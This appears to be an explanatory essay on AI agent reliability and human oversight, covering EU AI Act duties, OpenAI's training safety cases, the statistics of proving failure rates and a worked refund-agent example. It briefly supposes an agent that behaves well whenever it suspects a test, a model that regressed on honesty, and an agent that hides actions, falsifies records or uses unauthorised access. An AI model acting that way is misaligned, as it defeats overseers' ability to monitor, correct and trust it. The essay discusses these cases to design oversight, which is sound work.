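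The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems.

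The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. More autonomy therefore calls for stronger oversight, but the article sets no level of reliability at which oversight may be relaxed. A company could still argue that a good record lowers the risk.

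Providers must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can display a warning, but the employer decides how many approvals a reviewer must handle per hour. Awareness may not help much, since Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare faults for long.

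Article 15 comes closer to a reliability requirement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The law requires an "appropriate" level but doesn't give a number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness rules.

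OpenAI's proposal applies earlier, while a developer is still training a model. It builds on the safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

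Bu's *OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines* (2026, in Chinese) describes the procedure. The documentation has to cover the model's training, the restricted environment it runs in, and live monitoring. Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Several senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a weakness that could invalidate the argument, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

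The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list but does not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

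Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce these rules, and the company is most likely to relax them when following them would hurt it most. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company now wants industry-wide thresholds that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. It cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

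### What proof costs

An agent can have a clean record because it is reliable or because it was lucky. If its true failure rate is f, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence:

**Upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

| Success rate to prove | Clean runs needed | Hours of work if each task takes the agent 16 hours |
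|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 4,800 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 48,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 480,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 4.8 million |

A hundred copies of an agent could do 48,000 hours of work in 20 days. Writing 3,000 realistic tasks and checking the results is harder. If a person needs an hour to check each result, the checking alone takes about a year and a half of full-time work.

Repeating a few tasks many times can't replace testing an agent on many different tasks, because coding agents often repeat the same mistake on the same task. An agent could attempt each of METR's 31 longest tasks 100 times without failing. But if an agent either always passes a task or always fails it, those 3,100 runs provide only as much evidence as 31 independent ones, and the true failure rate could still be about 9%.

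The test is also hard to pass. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The chance is 22% at a failure rate of 0.05% and 74% at 0.01%. To pass more often than not, an agent has to fail several times less often than the standard allows. A company can allow some failures if it tests for longer, such as one failure in about 4,700 runs or two in about 6,300.

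Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's far stricter target for aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving that rate by flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on 16-hour tasks fails about once in 16,000 hours. Most failures are not catastrophic, but if one in 1,000 were, the agent would cause a catastrophe about every 16 million hours, roughly 60 times as often as the aviation target allows.

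Engineers avoid the impossible test by reasoning from the parts of a system. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 hours, they all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that one safeguard fails no more than once in 1,000 hours takes only about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. A safety case can combine such evidence into an argument about the whole system. As with Anthropic's case for Opus 4, the argument is weaker if the safeguards are not independent. For example, an agent may share blind spots with the AI model that checks its actions.

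### Why fast progress strains oversight

The more reliable an agent gets, the less its supervisors can learn from its failures. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and people review 5% of them, they see two or three failures a month when it fails 5% of the time, but only about one every 20 months when it fails 0.1% of the time. Even a company that found every failure would struggle to notice a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The average would go from one failure a month to three, but an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would still have three or more failures in about 8% of months.

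Princeton University recommends a reporting system for agent failures like aviation's system for safety incidents. If 100 such companies pooled their records, each could study about 100 failures a month instead of one. But the companies would first have to find the failures, and few would have much reason to publish them.

Reviewers also lose practice as agents become more reliable. Someone who checks 100 tasks a week sees five failures a week if the agent fails 5% of the time, but only one every ten weeks if it fails 0.1% of the time. Companies can plant fake errors to keep reviewers in practice, but only at finding the kinds of mistake they have thought of.

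Evidence of an agent's reliability also goes out of date, because results for one model do not carry over to the next. At 1,000 tasks a month, it takes three months to collect 3,000 results, even if people check every one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty. A company that switched models because of higher accuracy scores could miss a similar decline.

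A company can keep the old model, along with the evidence of its reliability, and give up whatever the new one does better. It could also run both on the same requests and check only the ones where they disagree. If they disagree on 2% of 3,000 requests, people check 60 instead of 3,000. This method misses any mistake that both models make.

No number of clean runs rules out deliberate harm. The 3/n formula assumes that future tasks resemble the test tasks, but an attacker looks for requests that don't, and a misaligned agent might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for deployment. OpenAI's proposed first threshold, which concerns whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, is more relevant to deliberate harm than any success rate.

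### A decision: should an agent pay refunds without approval?

An invented example shows how these problems affect an ordinary decision. An online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a person approves every refund it proposes. The shop is considering dropping approval for refunds under $100. The agent proposes about 10,000 of these a month, averaging $40. Each approval takes two minutes and costs $1.

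Shop refunds are not among the fields that Cuatrecasas lists, so Articles 14 and 15 would probably not apply. The shop would still be responsible for its agent's mistakes. Princeton University cites a 2024 Canadian case against Air Canada, which established that a company is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

The τ-bench results are discouraging, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. But the shop's requests may be much simpler than the airline's, so the shop needs to measure the agent's failure rate on its own requests. Its past approvals are not good enough evidence, because people who approve almost everything may have approved mistakes too. A better test is to have reviewers decide 3,000 randomly chosen cases without seeing what the agent proposed. At five minutes each, this takes 250 hours and costs $7,500, less than the shop spends on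 approvals in a month.

If the reviewers find two wrong refunds, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.2%. At that rate, the agent would make about 21 wrong refunds a month, which would cost at most $2,100. Proving the agent's reliability takes little work here because refunds are short, common and easy to check, unlike the 16-hour tasks in the table.

The agent could misread a new policy and refund everyone, or a trick that fools it could spread online. Ordinary refunds come to about $13,000 a day, so the shop could limit its worst-case loss by blocking further payments once the day's total reaches $20,000. The payment system should enforce this limit, because an agent that is making these mistakes might also fail to follow an instruction to stop.

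Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for controls on an action's stakes, whether it can be undone, and what the agent's design lets it do. It classes financial transactions as irreversible. The shop can make refunds reversible for a time by holding each payment for 48 hours, like the delay that Railway added after the PocketOS accident. It could then cancel most of a bad day's refunds. Wrongly refused refunds are harder to put right, because many customers would give up and the shop would never learn of the mistake, so people should continue to decide refusals.

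In an example from Princeton University, an agent approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. A customer allowed three attempts would get the refund about 94% of the time. The shop should send repeated requests to a person. It should also pay testers to try to trick the agent, because the 3,000 random cases would contain few serious attempts at fraud.

If the agent does well on all four counts, the shop can reasonably let it pay small refunds to established customers without approval. Reviewers should still decide 500 random cases a month, at a cost of $1,250. After paying for those reviews and losing up to $2,100 to wrong refunds, the shop would save at least $6,650 a month.

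Any of the following should restore approval:

1. Reviewers find three or more wrong refunds in a month's 500 cases. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, this happens by chance in about 1.4% of months. If the rate has risen to 1%, it happens in about 88%.
2. The daily total reaches its limit.
3. The shop changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the refund policy. Approval should stay in place until the agent passes new tests.
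4. The agent hides an action, falsifies a record or uses access that nobody gave it. One case is enough, because it suggests something other than a random mistake. A failed attempt should count too, as Mowshowitz argues for misalignment incidents in training.

The monthly sample would catch a collapse in reliability but could easily miss a small decline. At a failure rate of 0.3%, it would trigger the first condition in only about 19% of months. The shop can tolerate this because the extra loss would be small, but a hospital using an agent to prescribe drugs could not.

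Human approval should return automatically, like the pauses in OpenAI's guidelines, because a manager under pressure to avoid delays might explain a warning away. The shop also needs enough staff to review the refunds. Approving 10,000 a month takes about 333 hours, the work of two full-time employees. If the shop had dismissed those employees to save money, its only safe option would be to stop paying refunds until it had hired and trained replacements.
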